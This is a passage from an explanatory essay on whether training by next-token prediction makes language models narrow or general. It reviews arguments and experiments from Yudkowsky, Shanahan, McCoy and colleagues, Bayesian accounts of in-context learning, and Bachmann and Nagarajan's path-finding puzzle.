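Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. The writer picks 89 and 97, multiplies them and prints "8633, 89, 97". The predictor sees 8633 first and has to find its factors. This is easy with small primes, but with primes of several hundred digits, a computer can still multiply them in an instant, while no publicly known method could find the factors in a practical amount of time. The same difficulty arises when a page prints a hash before the text it was calculated from, because a hash is a scrambled code that a computer can easily calculate from a text but can't feasibly reverse.

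Yudkowsky contrasts prediction with imitation. An imitator could produce convincing examples by choosing its own primes and multiplying them, as the writer did, but a predictor has to find the writer's primes from their product.

Most of the essay's other examples are closer to ordinary writing. The results section of a scientific paper reports experimental results that its authors may not have known beforehand. News reports describe events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. Writing also differs from prediction in the time available, since someone may spend an hour on a rap verse, but the network has to predict each word of it in a fixed number of steps.

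Predicting which mistakes a person will make doesn't require being equally error-prone. Yudkowsky imagines someone making up nonsense words, and a mind that reads the first few, along with the person's entire social media history, and gives a 20% probability to the next one being "mongo". That prediction would take extraordinary insight, even though making up the word takes no effort. The predictor also wouldn't have to think like the person, just as people who chip flint handaxes can predict how the stone will break without working like flint.

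Yudkowsky concludes that predicting human text is harder than being a human, and that systems trained to do it probably won't think as humans do. The prime-number example alone shows that the task can require more than human ability. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes the same reply to people who think the smartest human writers set the limit for such systems.

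A task can be extremely hard without being general. Factoring large numbers, for example, is beyond anyone's ability but is still a single task. Text prediction is broad because people write about many different things, as Radford and Gwern argue. Yudkowsky adds, through his examples, that many of those things have no upper limit of skill. A reader pointed out in a comment under his essay that almost every task lacks such a limit, including chess and calculating the digits of pi.

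Another commenter objects to the title, arguing that the essay shows the models are trained to predict but doesn't show that the trained models are fundamentally predictors. A third defends the essay, saying it was only about incentives and that training keeps rewarding improvement after a model passes human ability.

That defence is right about some of the examples. A model that understands chemistry slightly better can predict experimental results slightly better, so training can improve it gradually. But partial understanding of a hash gives almost no advantage, and a model of limited size would do better to use its capacity elsewhere. The same is true of "mongo". When only a complete solution improves prediction, the incentive to find one may never have any effect.

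Sutskever suggested a more practical way for a predictor to exceed the people it learned from. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he proposed asking a sufficiently capable model what someone with great insight and ability would do. Even if no such person exists, a model that had learned how people's characteristics affect their behaviour might be able to extrapolate. This is a conjecture, and only experiments can show whether trained models would extrapolate well.

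### From the ideal predictor to a trained one

Gwern found the argument from perfect prediction "logically impeccable" but was not convinced by it before GPT-3. Theorists had already described algorithms that would solve every problem if they could run on a computer larger than the universe, and next-token prediction might have been just as impractical. Passages that require logic are rare, and the web might not contain enough text for them to influence training much. Models might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason, or might need to be impossibly large.

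GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind because it learned new tasks from a few examples and its error kept falling with size, in line with forecasts based on earlier measurements. The sixth step of the argument therefore rests on experience with particular models. The sceptical essay *larger language models may disappoint you* accepts that enthusiasts know this. They need some idea of when a model will be close enough to the ideal, and their main evidence was that GPT-3 was noticeably smarter than GPT-2.

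A model's prediction score alone is not enough to work out what the model will be able to do. According to the forum comment *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, it isn't obvious from a score of 0.80 bits per character on a standard text that a model will be useful when one scoring 0.90 is largely useless. Gwern also knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively where GPT-3's new abilities would appear.

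Sutskever has since become more doubtful about trained models. In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Ilya Sutskever*), he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he expected another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform what models could do. That forecast, which came before the 2026 loss figures, is compatible with what he had said about the detective novel, because a task can require understanding that a particular system hasn't acquired.

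A second difficulty is that a model can often predict text well from simple cues. Shannon remarked that good prediction generally needs only a fairly small number of preceding letters, and GPT-2's answers to "who" questions show that a model can get some answers right with a crude rule. Gwern agrees that "neural nets are lazy" and learn shortcuts and memorised fragments first, because these are the easiest to find. But he argues that shortcuts stop working as the data become larger and more varied, and that at some point a general procedure takes up less of the network than all the special cases it replaces.

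How strongly training favours a general method over memorised answers depends on how varied the examples are, and on whether enough of them appear in the training text for the difference to matter. In the case of addition, Gwern guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a model that adds them correctly, as GPT-3 could, may have memorised the answers. There are 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, far too many to store that way. For a skill that people rarely write about, shortcuts may always be enough.

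People also have knowledge that they never write down, but Sutskever argues in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* that text contains more of it than one would expect. Models trained only on text could tell that red is more like orange than like blue, although they had never seen a colour. This kind of information enters text slowly. A person hears perhaps one or two billion words in a lifetime and needs eyes to learn about colour, but a network that reads trillions of words can learn much of it from text. Sutskever compares this to an exchange rate between words and images, but accepts that images also contain things that text doesn't capture.

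Mahoney argues that written tests seem to examine only knowledge that a person could get from writing. A blind person, for example, can learn that the sky is blue by being told. People can't learn to swim or recognise a face from writing alone, but no written test could examine those skills either. On this view, text prediction covers every task people can do in text, but not everything people can do.

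What a model can learn from text depends on what people chose to record. Estate agents' listings give a house's details and price but hardly ever explain how the agent set the price. A model that learns to predict the price has to learn something like the agent's judgement, although nobody has described it. But if the agent lowered the price because of a smell in the hallway and didn't mention the smell, the model can learn only how often such unexplained discounts occur.

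## The case that the training objective settles neither answer

The arguments for narrowness and for generality both draw conclusions about the trained model from the training objective. On a third view, neither conclusion follows, because what developers train a system to do and what the system then does are separate facts. The objective may suggest what to look for in a model, but researchers still have to examine the model to find out what it does.

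### The redescription fallacy

Millière and Buckner separate what researchers can know before training, such as the objective, from what they can learn only from a trained model. The redescription fallacy is the mistake of treating a fact from before training as a finding about the trained model. For example, someone starts with "developers pretrain the model to reduce its error on the next token", concludes that "all it does is predict tokens", and then concludes that "it can't reason".

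Millière and Buckner find two mistakes in this. It ignores post-training, which optimises the model for other things, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Talking only about base models avoids the first mistake but not the second. For example, a model that predicts the total on a receipt by adding up the prices is doing addition as well as predicting a token.

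In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) set two conditions for explaining away a model's apparent reasoning. The token-prediction explanation must be incompatible with the reasoning explanation, and it must be the better of the two.

Proponents of this view doubt that explaining a model's output as token prediction usually competes with explaining it as reasoning. Most people accept that an action can have both a neurological and a psychological explanation, so anyone who thinks token prediction rules out reasoning needs to explain why the two kinds of explanation conflict in a model but not in a person. "It predicts tokens" is the simpler explanation, but it fits every possible output equally well, so we can't use it to predict which problems a model will get wrong.

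They accept that a model's training can sometimes be enough to explain what it writes. The training text is full of people describing their experiences, which is enough to explain why a model produces similar descriptions, whether or not it has any experiences. This explanation works less well when a model correctly answers a sum that appears nowhere in the training text.

### What the outputs are for

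In an earlier paper, *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue that calling LLMs "just" next-token predictors leaves out what the outputs do for the people who use them. Someone who asks for a joke wants tokens that add up to a joke. They imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so calling them next-token predictors doesn't explain why the baseball model is good on 1970s pitchers and bad at explaining how to whisk an egg. A defender of the label can reply that the baseball model learned from text about baseball, but that explanation depends on what the tokens were about, which the label leaves out.

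They also ask why people who call a language model just a token predictor don't call it just a number cruncher, since at a lower level it only does arithmetic on arrays of numbers. They think this is because its developers designed it to predict tokens, which gave it that function, and later design can give it others. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. After children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, which made it a toy. WD-40 was designed to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company doesn't seem to have reformulated it for that purpose, so on this account it is still a water displacer. Post-training makes assistants more like Play-Doh, since developers adjust the model to answer questions and give advice.

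This argument doesn't cover base models, which are closer to WD-40. For those, the paper relies on a comparison with the "gene's-eye view" of evolution, which treats genes as the only units of selection. Critics of that view object that genes have to work together in a genome, and that whole organisms live or die. Similarly, describing a model as picking one token at a time explains how it assembles a sentence, but leaves out what it has learned about how the tokens in a sensible answer fit together.

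A thing can have a function without performing it well, as a stopped clock still has the function of telling the time. If assistants are advice-givers, we can hold them to the standards for advice, but we don't yet know whether they meet those standards or on how many subjects.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber criticise a view they call popular among AI modellers, and they quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan as stating it explicitly. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) called it "an engineering fact" that a language model does next-token prediction. He argued that asking a model who first walked on the Moon amounts to asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of public text. But he also wrote that next-token prediction was enough to solve some reasoning problems a model had never seen, and denied that models cut and paste from their training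 text.

The 2022 paper even contains a thought experiment that supports the third view. Human raters train a network from scratch by approving or rejecting its output, which is random at first. After a geological age, the network is about as capable as a conventionally trained model. Shanahan concludes that the final product matters more than the process that produced it.

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, replied to the criticism by denying any reductionist intent. The earlier paper had stated that many tasks "can be reduced to next-token prediction". Shanahan now preferred "cast as", which describes how to pose a problem to a model without suggesting that prediction is all the model does to solve it.

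Shanahan remains cautious mostly about words such as "belief". A bare model is a function from tokens to probabilities, and it does nothing until a program runs it. A simple chatbot built on it can't check whether a pot is full of water. The word "belief" fits better as developers add images, tools and perhaps a robot body.

The 2022 paper also makes the stronger claim that a bare model's internal mechanisms, "whatever they are", can't in themselves be sensitive to whether a sentence is true. Shanahan inferred this from what the model is for and from its lack of contact with the world, without examining any mechanism. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, object to this general approach. They point out that models learn to represent the grammatical structure of a sentence, although the training objective doesn't refer to grammar.

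### Evolution, brains and sums

The Argument cited post-training as a reason not to call assistants next-token predictors. Some readers objected that post-training only adds layers to a machine that still basically predicts tokens. Scott Alexander responded to this objection in 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, with an argument that also applies to base models.

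Alexander describes people at several levels. Evolution selected our ancestors for surviving and reproducing. The genome can't contain a native language or a mother's face, because these differ between cultures and individuals. It could in theory contain instructions for walking, but it is too small for that to be worthwhile. Evolution therefore produced brains that learn. According to the theory of predictive coding, a brain learns by constantly predicting what its senses will detect next and correcting its errors. A child might learn addition partly by predicting the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". Yet someone doing a sum is thinking about carrying the one, not about reproduction or predicting a sensation.

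In the analogy, AI companies correspond to evolution, and next-token prediction corresponds to predicting sensory input. What the network computes is a separate question, as it is for the person doing the sum. Alexander's example is a circuit that Claude uses to predict line breaks by comparing quantities geometrically.

The analogy with evolution is a good counterexample to the redescription fallacy. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, yet they also do mathematics, so a system can do more than it was selected for. But an invalid argument can still have a true conclusion. Evolution also selected ticks for reproduction, and a tick does little except find hosts, feed and breed. Someone who knew only the selection criterion couldn't tell whether the result would have narrow abilities or general ones.

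The analogy is much weaker evidence that language models will be like people. Alexander admits that comparing reproduction with next-token prediction is "slightly off", since evolution corresponds to the companies that choose the training method. Predicting sensory input is a closer match to next-token prediction, but predictive coding, which holds that the brain does this, is only one theory of the brain.

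Even if the theory is right, brains learn under different conditions. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, accept much of the comparison between brains and language models, and think that reducing prediction error can be enough to learn a complex picture of the world. But they point out that animals act, perceive the effects and learn from them, and that language models mostly lacked this loop. During pretraining, the text stays the same whatever the model predicts. They compare pretraining to overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes to other speakers, in other years and contexts.

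They considered this difference a matter of degree and expected developers to reduce it. Reinforcement learning with tools partly reduces it, because the model's commands affect what it reads next, but it is a form of post-training. Evolution also tested whole bodies in a physical world, where misjudging a tiger could be fatal. If people owe some of their generality to acting in that world, human generality is weaker evidence of what a system can learn from text alone.

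### The same leap from the other side

A general objective does not make a model general, either. A developer could count how often each word follows each other word in trillions of words of text, and use the resulting table to predict the next word. This would fit the table to the same objective as a large language model, on the same text, but the table will never multiply or translate, because it can store only facts about pairs of words.

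A defender can fairly reply that the argument for generality is about systems that predict well, and that the table doesn't predict well. But generality then depends on how well a particular system predicts and how it does so, and the objective determines neither.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues make the same point about tests of whether a model can work out what people believe. In a typical question, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the model has to predict where Sally will look. A model may answer correctly because it can keep track of beliefs, or because the question resembles others in its training text. Training on next-token prediction is compatible with both explanations, so we can't infer from it whether the model will answer correctly when the story is changed.

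They also call next-token prediction on broad data "an ideal generalist training objective", since so many tasks can be framed as predicting the next token. This is compatible with their caution because the phrase describes the training task, and they accept that a model may still fail to learn logical reasoning from the examples it receives.

### How training can constrain a model

The best reply to the third view is that objectives and data do affect what a system learns, often in predictable ways. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that we should understand language models through the problem they were trained to solve, which is autoregression, or predicting each token from the ones before it. Biologists take the same approach to animals. For example, Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds each year, have better spatial memory than scrub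 jays, which rely less on stored food. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this approach as analysis at the computational level, which starts from the problem and leaves the mechanism open.

McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference. They reason from Bayes' rule:

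$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \, P(\text{output})$$

Suppose the input is a message in a simple cipher and the output is the decoded sentence. The first term on the right measures how well a candidate sentence fits the coded message, and the second measures how likely that sentence is in ordinary text. Only one sentence fits exactly, so a model that had fully learned the cipher would not need the second term. If a model has learned the cipher imperfectly, several candidates will seem to fit, and its output will tend towards the one most likely in ordinary text. In one example, GPT-4 decoded a sentence about something not being planned as one about an apocalypse.

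The experiments compared easier and harder versions of the same tasks. Rot-13 is a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and Pig Latin is a children's word game that rearranges the sounds of each word.

| Task for GPT-4 | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | Likely sentence as the answer: 51% | Unlikely word sequence: 13% |
| Reversing a sequence of words | Likely sentence as the answer: 97% | Unlikely word sequence: 53% |
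| Encoding in rot-13 | Likely sentence as the input: 21% | Unlikely word sequence: 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Most common variant: 42% | Rare variant: 23% |

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) later found the same pattern, with higher scores, in OpenAI's o1. On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely. These models are now old, so the scores mainly show that the effects of training can persist through later training.

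McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder for language models than others, and say explicitly that they don't mean models can't do them. A system can have more difficulty with some tasks and still be general. They compare this difficulty to back pain in humans, who can walk on two legs but whose back pain biologists trace partly to a body plan that evolved for walking on four.

It is also hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the objective. McCoy and colleagues list the data and the architecture as influences too. Rot-13 is about 60 times more common online than a cipher that shifts letters by two places, and anyone would be better at the cipher they had practised more. GPT-4 had also been through post-training, which McCoy and colleagues left out of their analysis because they assumed that the much longer pretraining phase mattered more.

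Researchers could test whether the objective itself imposes a limit by training models that differ only in their objective and checking whether a weakness appears with one objective but not the other. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) compares ordinary language models with diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens in a flexible order. When prompts asked for the answer before the reasoning, ordinary models became much less accurate, while diffusion models mostly didn't. The diffusion models tended to settle on the answer late, even though it came first in the text. This suggests a limit on models that write from left to right, but the models would have to match in data, size and later training before that limit could be attributed to the objective. An ordinary model can also avoid the problem by writing its reasoning first.

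To find out whether a limit comes from the data, researchers can withhold one kind of example from training and then test the model on it. Millière and Buckner cite models trained only on text in which subjects stood next to their verbs. The models still made verbs agree with subjects many words away, so this gap in the data didn't limit what they learned. Other limits come from the architecture. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a given kind of transformer can't solve a problem, however it's trained. Even then, changing the design or letting the model write out intermediate steps may remove the limit.

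### Why behaviour alone may not be enough

Like the training objective, tests of the trained model can mislead. Ned Block imagined a machine, Blockhead, that looks up its replies in a database of every sensible conversation up to some length. Within that length, it could converse as well as an intelligent person, and no question would reveal that it was only looking up replies.

Real language models can't work this way. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible sequences of 100 tokens, and even the tiny fraction that make sense would be far too many to store. Millière and Buckner add that models memorise some passages word for word, but have a limited capacity to do so and also produce text that isn't in their training data. They take more seriously the sceptical argument that models interpolate, meaning that they succeed on cases similar to their training examples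 and become unreliable elsewhere. A test of familiar cases can't distinguish interpolation from a general method.

Linguists and psychologists distinguish performance, how well someone does on a task, from competence, the underlying ability. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues imagine a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The student may have memorised the tutor's questions. A language model's score can overstate its competence in the same way if the test questions were in its training text, or if some superficial feature reveals the answers.

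Performance can also fall short of competence. Language models used to have trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues compare this to a problem of perception, because the model receives the word as a few tokens, not as individual letters. But that can't be the whole explanation. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 single-token words, and it spelled 99.9% of them correctly, so it had learned which letters those tokens contained. Models of that period may therefore also have had trouble with the counting.

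Another example is a riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says, "that boy is my son". Models correctly answered that the surgeon was his mother, but some gave the same answer when the riddle stated that his mother had died. Many people similarly answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. We don't conclude from this that they can't reason, so one such failure is also weak evidence that a model can't.

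Sceptics can use the distinction between performance and competence to explain away every success as the result of shortcuts, and enthusiasts can use it to explain away every failure as the result of distractions, so each explanation needs its own test. If tokens cause the counting mistakes, spacing out the letters should prevent them. If a model relies on a superficial clue, removing the clue should lower its score.

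Looking inside two systems can reveal differences that their behaviour doesn't show. Blockhead and a system that reasons might print the same reply about where Sally will look for her marble. If researchers could change the marble's location in the reasoning system's internal record of the story, its later answers about the marble should change to match. In Blockhead, they could only edit a single stored line, which would leave every other line unchanged.

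## What minimising prediction error does and does not require

The mathematics of the training objective partly supports the case for generality. The best possible predictor of varied text would need a wide range of abilities, but a model can come close to the best possible score while lacking many of them. Next-token training also often fails to teach models to solve one simple puzzle, even though solving it would lower the loss.

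### A weighted sum over kinds of text

A training corpus mixes recipes, court rulings, Java programs and much else. If text of kind $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the tokens, and the model's average loss on that kind is $L_k$, then its overall loss is

$$L = \sum_k w_k L_k$$

A kind of text can be as narrow as "tokens that depend on a long division". Each kind has a minimum loss that no predictor can beat, because writers make choices nobody could foresee. A model reaches that minimum only if its probabilities match how often each token actually follows. The lowest possible total loss therefore requires the best possible prediction on every kind of text in the corpus, however rare, which is the many-tasks argument in mathematical form.

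The training corpus, rather than the objective, determines how much each kind of text counts toward the loss. Doubling the share of code in the corpus doubles the weight on predicting code well, and learning French would not lower the loss of a model trained only on English weather reports. Whether next-token prediction contains many tasks therefore depends on the text being predicted.

Suppose a skill affects the prediction of one token in every 10,000. Without the skill, a model gives the right token a probability of 10%, and with it, almost 100%. Learning the skill reduces the loss on each of those tokens by about $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits. Averaged over all tokens, the loss falls by only 0.00033 bits per token, which would be invisible on most graphs of a training run. But a corpus of 10 trillion tokens contains a billion tokens that depend on the skill, so the total loss falls by about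 3.3 billion bits, or 415 megabytes.

A model that lacked a hundred such skills would have a loss only 0.033 bits per token higher, so sceptics can argue that a very good score is compatible with many missing abilities. Defenders of generality can point to the total saving over the training data. Each skill improves prediction on a billion tokens, and training adjusts the weights after every batch, whether or not the average loss visibly changes. A compressor could use up to 415 megabytes to store one skill and still produce a smaller total output.

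The arithmetic is right on both sides, but the total holds only if nothing simpler than the skill would save most of the bits. For example, a crude rule might raise the right token's probability from 10% to 80%, which saves 3 of the 3.32 bits. Once a model has learned that rule, the full skill saves only another 0.32 bits each time, so the reward for learning it has fallen by about nine-tenths.

### Working out the task from the prompt

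In in-context learning, a model picks up a task from instructions or examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The objective rewards this because text seldom comes with a label saying what kind it is, so a good predictor has to work that out from the preceding tokens. While the task is still uncertain, the best prediction is an average over the possible tasks, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

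$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{task}} P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt}) \; p(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}, \text{task})$$

Bayes' rule gives the weights. Suppose a prompt contains a list, and the probability that it pairs English words with French translations is 1% before any entries are seen. An entry such as "bread: pain" is 50 times more likely if the list contains translations than if it doesn't. The odds start at 1 to 99. The first such entry multiplies them by 50, giving 50 to 99, or a probability of about 34%. A second gives 2,500 to 99, or 96%.

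The prediction changes with these weights. Suppose the next entry begins "cheese:", and "fromage" has a 90% probability if the list contains translations and almost none otherwise. A predictor that averages correctly gives "fromage" a probability of 0.9% with no examples, 30% after one and 87% after two.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI tested GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on more than two dozen datasets without further training. The prompt contained an instruction alone, an instruction with one example, or an instruction with as many examples as would fit, usually 10 to 100. On the questions about a passage, where GPT-2 had scored 55 and people score 89, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several. On the TriviaQA quiz, which it had to answer without looking anything up, it scored 64.3%, 68.0% and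 71.2%. The last figure was the best yet for a system that couldn't look up answers, even counting systems trained specifically for the quiz.

GPT-3 could also unscramble words, do three-digit arithmetic and use a new word in a sentence after being given one definition. It still did poorly on some reading tests and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller models and found that scores rose faster with model size when the prompt included several examples than when it included none. They also looked for test questions that had leaked into the training data and flagged or left out the few datasets where leaks might have inflated the results.

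Adding examples to GPT-3's prompt raised its score by only 3.5 points on questions about a passage and 7 points on a quiz, perhaps because the instructions had already mostly identified the task. Brown and colleagues did not settle whether GPT-3 was learning new tasks from its prompt or recognising tasks from its training.

The Bayesian account makes that distinction less sharp, because a task can have unknown parts. Suppose the training text contains many lists of examples, each following a rule of the form "multiply by *a* and add *b*". The examples "3 gives 11" and "5 gives 17" then determine the rule "multiply by 3 and add 2", even if no training text used those values of *a* and *b*. The model would recognise the family of rules and learn the particular one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) works through a similar case with linear rules and noisy examples, in which the model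 also learns how much weight to give the examples.

### Why training should lead to Bayesian prediction

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) had already explained why training on many tasks should produce predictions like these. In their setup, training picks a task at random, generates a sequence from it and scores the model's predictions without revealing the task. The expected loss is a weighted sum over tasks, and the predictor that minimises it is the Bayesian average.

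This ideal predictor does almost as well as one that is told the task. If the task had probability $P$ beforehand, the total extra loss is at most $-\log_2 P$ bits, however long the sequence is. For the translation task, which started at 1%, this limit is 6.6 bits. The average extra loss per token therefore approaches zero as the text gets longer.

The starting probabilities matter because examples alone never determine the task. Ortega and colleagues give the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, which continues with 5 if the rule is counting but with 29 if the rule is a certain fourth-degree polynomial. A predictor trained on text with far more counting than such polynomials will give 5 a higher probability than 29.

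A network doesn't have to carry out Bayes' rule explicitly to make such predictions. Training can do the heavy computation in advance and produce a function that gives roughly the same answers, which researchers call amortised inference. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) tested this on prediction problems and on repeated choices between gambles with unknown odds. The trained networks behaved much like the ideal Bayesian solutions, and the internal computations of the two were similar enough that each could approximately simulate the other.

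This result depends on an assumption, stated by Ortega and colleagues, that the new sequence comes from one of the sources in the training mixture. The theory guarantees nothing about a task that has no counterpart in that mixture. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise says that the method a network learns is useful only relative to a population of tasks.

Prompts are also unlike ordinary documents, because they join together unrelated examples. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2021) addresses this difference. It assumes that a hidden "concept" governs each training document, and that given the concept, the document follows a hidden Markov model, a simple random process that moves between unseen states and emits tokens. It also assumes that the language model matches the distribution of these documents exactly. It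 proves that the language model's predictions then approach the best possible ones as the number of examples grows, provided that the examples distinguish the right concept clearly enough to outweigh the confusing joins between them. This shows that in-context learning can arise from prediction, but because real documents are much more complicated than hidden Markov models, it doesn't show that GPT-3's arose in this way.

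Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split the error into a trained network's shortfall from the ideal predictor and the uncertainty that even the ideal predictor would have. In their model, uncertainty about which type of task the prompt contains shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, as it does when each example multiplies the odds by 50. They also prove an upper limit on the shortfall, based on the number and length of the network's training prompts, but only for a simplified transformer that gives equal attention to every earlier position.

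The Bayesian account explains in-context learning after the fact better than it predicts it. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that researchers neither know nor control the hidden variable that a language model is supposed to average over. Nobody can list GPT-3's possible tasks with their starting probabilities, so we can't use the theory to predict which tasks GPT-3 will learn from two examples and which it won't learn from fifty.

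### Combining skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, try to derive broad competence from the loss. In their theory, understanding a piece of text requires a few skills, drawn at random from a long list. They assume that as a model's loss approaches the minimum, its errors on comprehension questions about these texts fall in proportion. Because the skills are mixed at random, a model that makes few errors overall can't be failing on most of the skills, or on most combinations of them.

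Arora and Goyal conclude that a model about ten times larger can handle combinations of twice as many skills equally well. The number of such combinations soon exceeds what a corpus could demonstrate. For example, 1,000 skills can form more than 8 trillion different sets of five. Arora and Goyal argue that a model that handled most of these sets would not be a stochastic parrot, because it couldn't have learned each set from its own examples.

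The conclusion depends on the assumption that text combines skills at random. In real text, calculus often appears alongside physics but rarely in a sonnet, so a model that does well on common combinations could do badly on rare ones with little effect on its loss. The theory also counts a model as competent at a skill if it usually gives correct answers to questions that involve the skill, even if it gets them by a shortcut.

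### A puzzle that next-token training fails to teach

These theories describe what a predictor would do if training brought its loss close to the minimum. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a puzzle on which training fails to do this.

The puzzle is a graph, a set of numbered points joined by arrows. Several separate paths lead out from a central starting point. For example, one path might run 7, 3, 9, 1, 4 and another 7, 5, 2, 8, 6. The prompt lists the arrows in random order and names the start, 7, and the goal, 4. The correct answer is the path from start to goal, "7, 3, 9, 1, 4".

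The path is easy to find by working backwards from 4. The only arrow to 4 comes from 1, and the only arrow to 1 comes from 9. Continuing this way leads to the start, and reversing the list gives the answer. But a model that writes from left to right has to choose between 3 and 5 right after 7, so it needs to have traced the path already.

The model can avoid learning this during training. When it learns to predict the 9, its input already contains the correct beginning of the answer, "7, 3", so it only needs to find the one arrow that leaves 3. The same shortcut works for every later point. Researchers call feeding in the correct beginning "teacher forcing". Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

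Once the model has learned the shortcut, only the choice between 3 and 5 still depends on tracing the path. Tracing it takes several lookups in a row, and one wrong lookup makes the result no better than a guess, so training can't reward the model for getting only some of them right. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) shows that learning the correct path from this point is at least as hard as learning parity, which is whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Parity is hard to learn from examples because changing any one digit reverses the answer.

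Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers and Mamba, a network of a different design, on 200,000 of these puzzles. All three followed arrows almost perfectly on most of the graphs but chose the first step at random. The table gives the results for the larger transformer, a version of GPT-2.

| Graph | Chance of guessing the path | Ordinary training | Answer written backwards | All answer tokens predicted at once |
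|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 points | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 paths of 5 points | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 paths of 5 points | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 paths of 5 points | 5% | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 2 paths of 20 points | 50% | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0% |

The test puzzles had the same shape as the training puzzles, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the model's failure. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a randomly chosen first step, models that had learned the shortcut followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

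The last column of the table shows results when meaningless placeholders replace the correct beginning of the answer during training, so the model can't use the shortcut. The larger transformer solved three of these five kinds of graph almost perfectly. It failed on the other two because it couldn't fit the training examples without the shortcut. The smaller transformer solved only the easiest kind, and Mamba solved none.

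This failure occurs even though tracing the path would lower the loss. With two paths, a model that guesses the first step has a loss of one bit there, while a model that can trace the path has none. Training usually doesn't find the path-tracing model. By the chain rule, some next-token predictor could represent the correct answers exactly, but a network won't necessarily learn to be that predictor.

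### Errors that build up during generation

A better-known criticism of next-token prediction, associated with the computer scientist Yann LeCun, is that small errors accumulate as a model writes. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the probability that a 200-token answer contains no errors is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%.

This calculation assumes that the model's next-token predictions are nearly always right, so it can't show that training failed to teach the model to predict well. It also treats every mistake as independent and permanent, but a surrounding program could check the output, go back to the mistake and try again, and a model may be able to correct itself.

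On the path puzzle, the model goes wrong at the first step. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave a small transformer the correct first step, its accuracy hardly fell, even on paths of 40 points. The model hasn't learned to tell which path leads to the goal, and checking and retrying wouldn't fix that. A program with the rules built in could reject wrong paths until the model happened to guess the right one, but then the program would be solving the puzzle.

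### How much the puzzle proves

In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) confirmed that transformers trained in the usual way fail on the original puzzle, even on graphs with only nine points and even with a constant supply of new examples. But Frydenlund found several small changes that allowed them to learn it while still using next-token prediction. These included hiding some of the answer's earlier tokens during training, mixing paths of different lengths, and asking for the path to a randomly chosen point along the way.

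Frydenlund argues that these changes work because they break the problem into smaller versions of itself. A model can learn to trace two steps back, then three, and so on. The original puzzle removes these easier cases by making every path the same length and always asking for the end. Some of the changes still leave the shortcut available, so the shortcut can't fully explain why models fail on the original puzzle. Ordinary text contains easy and hard versions of many problems, which is a reason to expect models to have less difficulty learning from it. However, none of the changes worked well on larger graphs.

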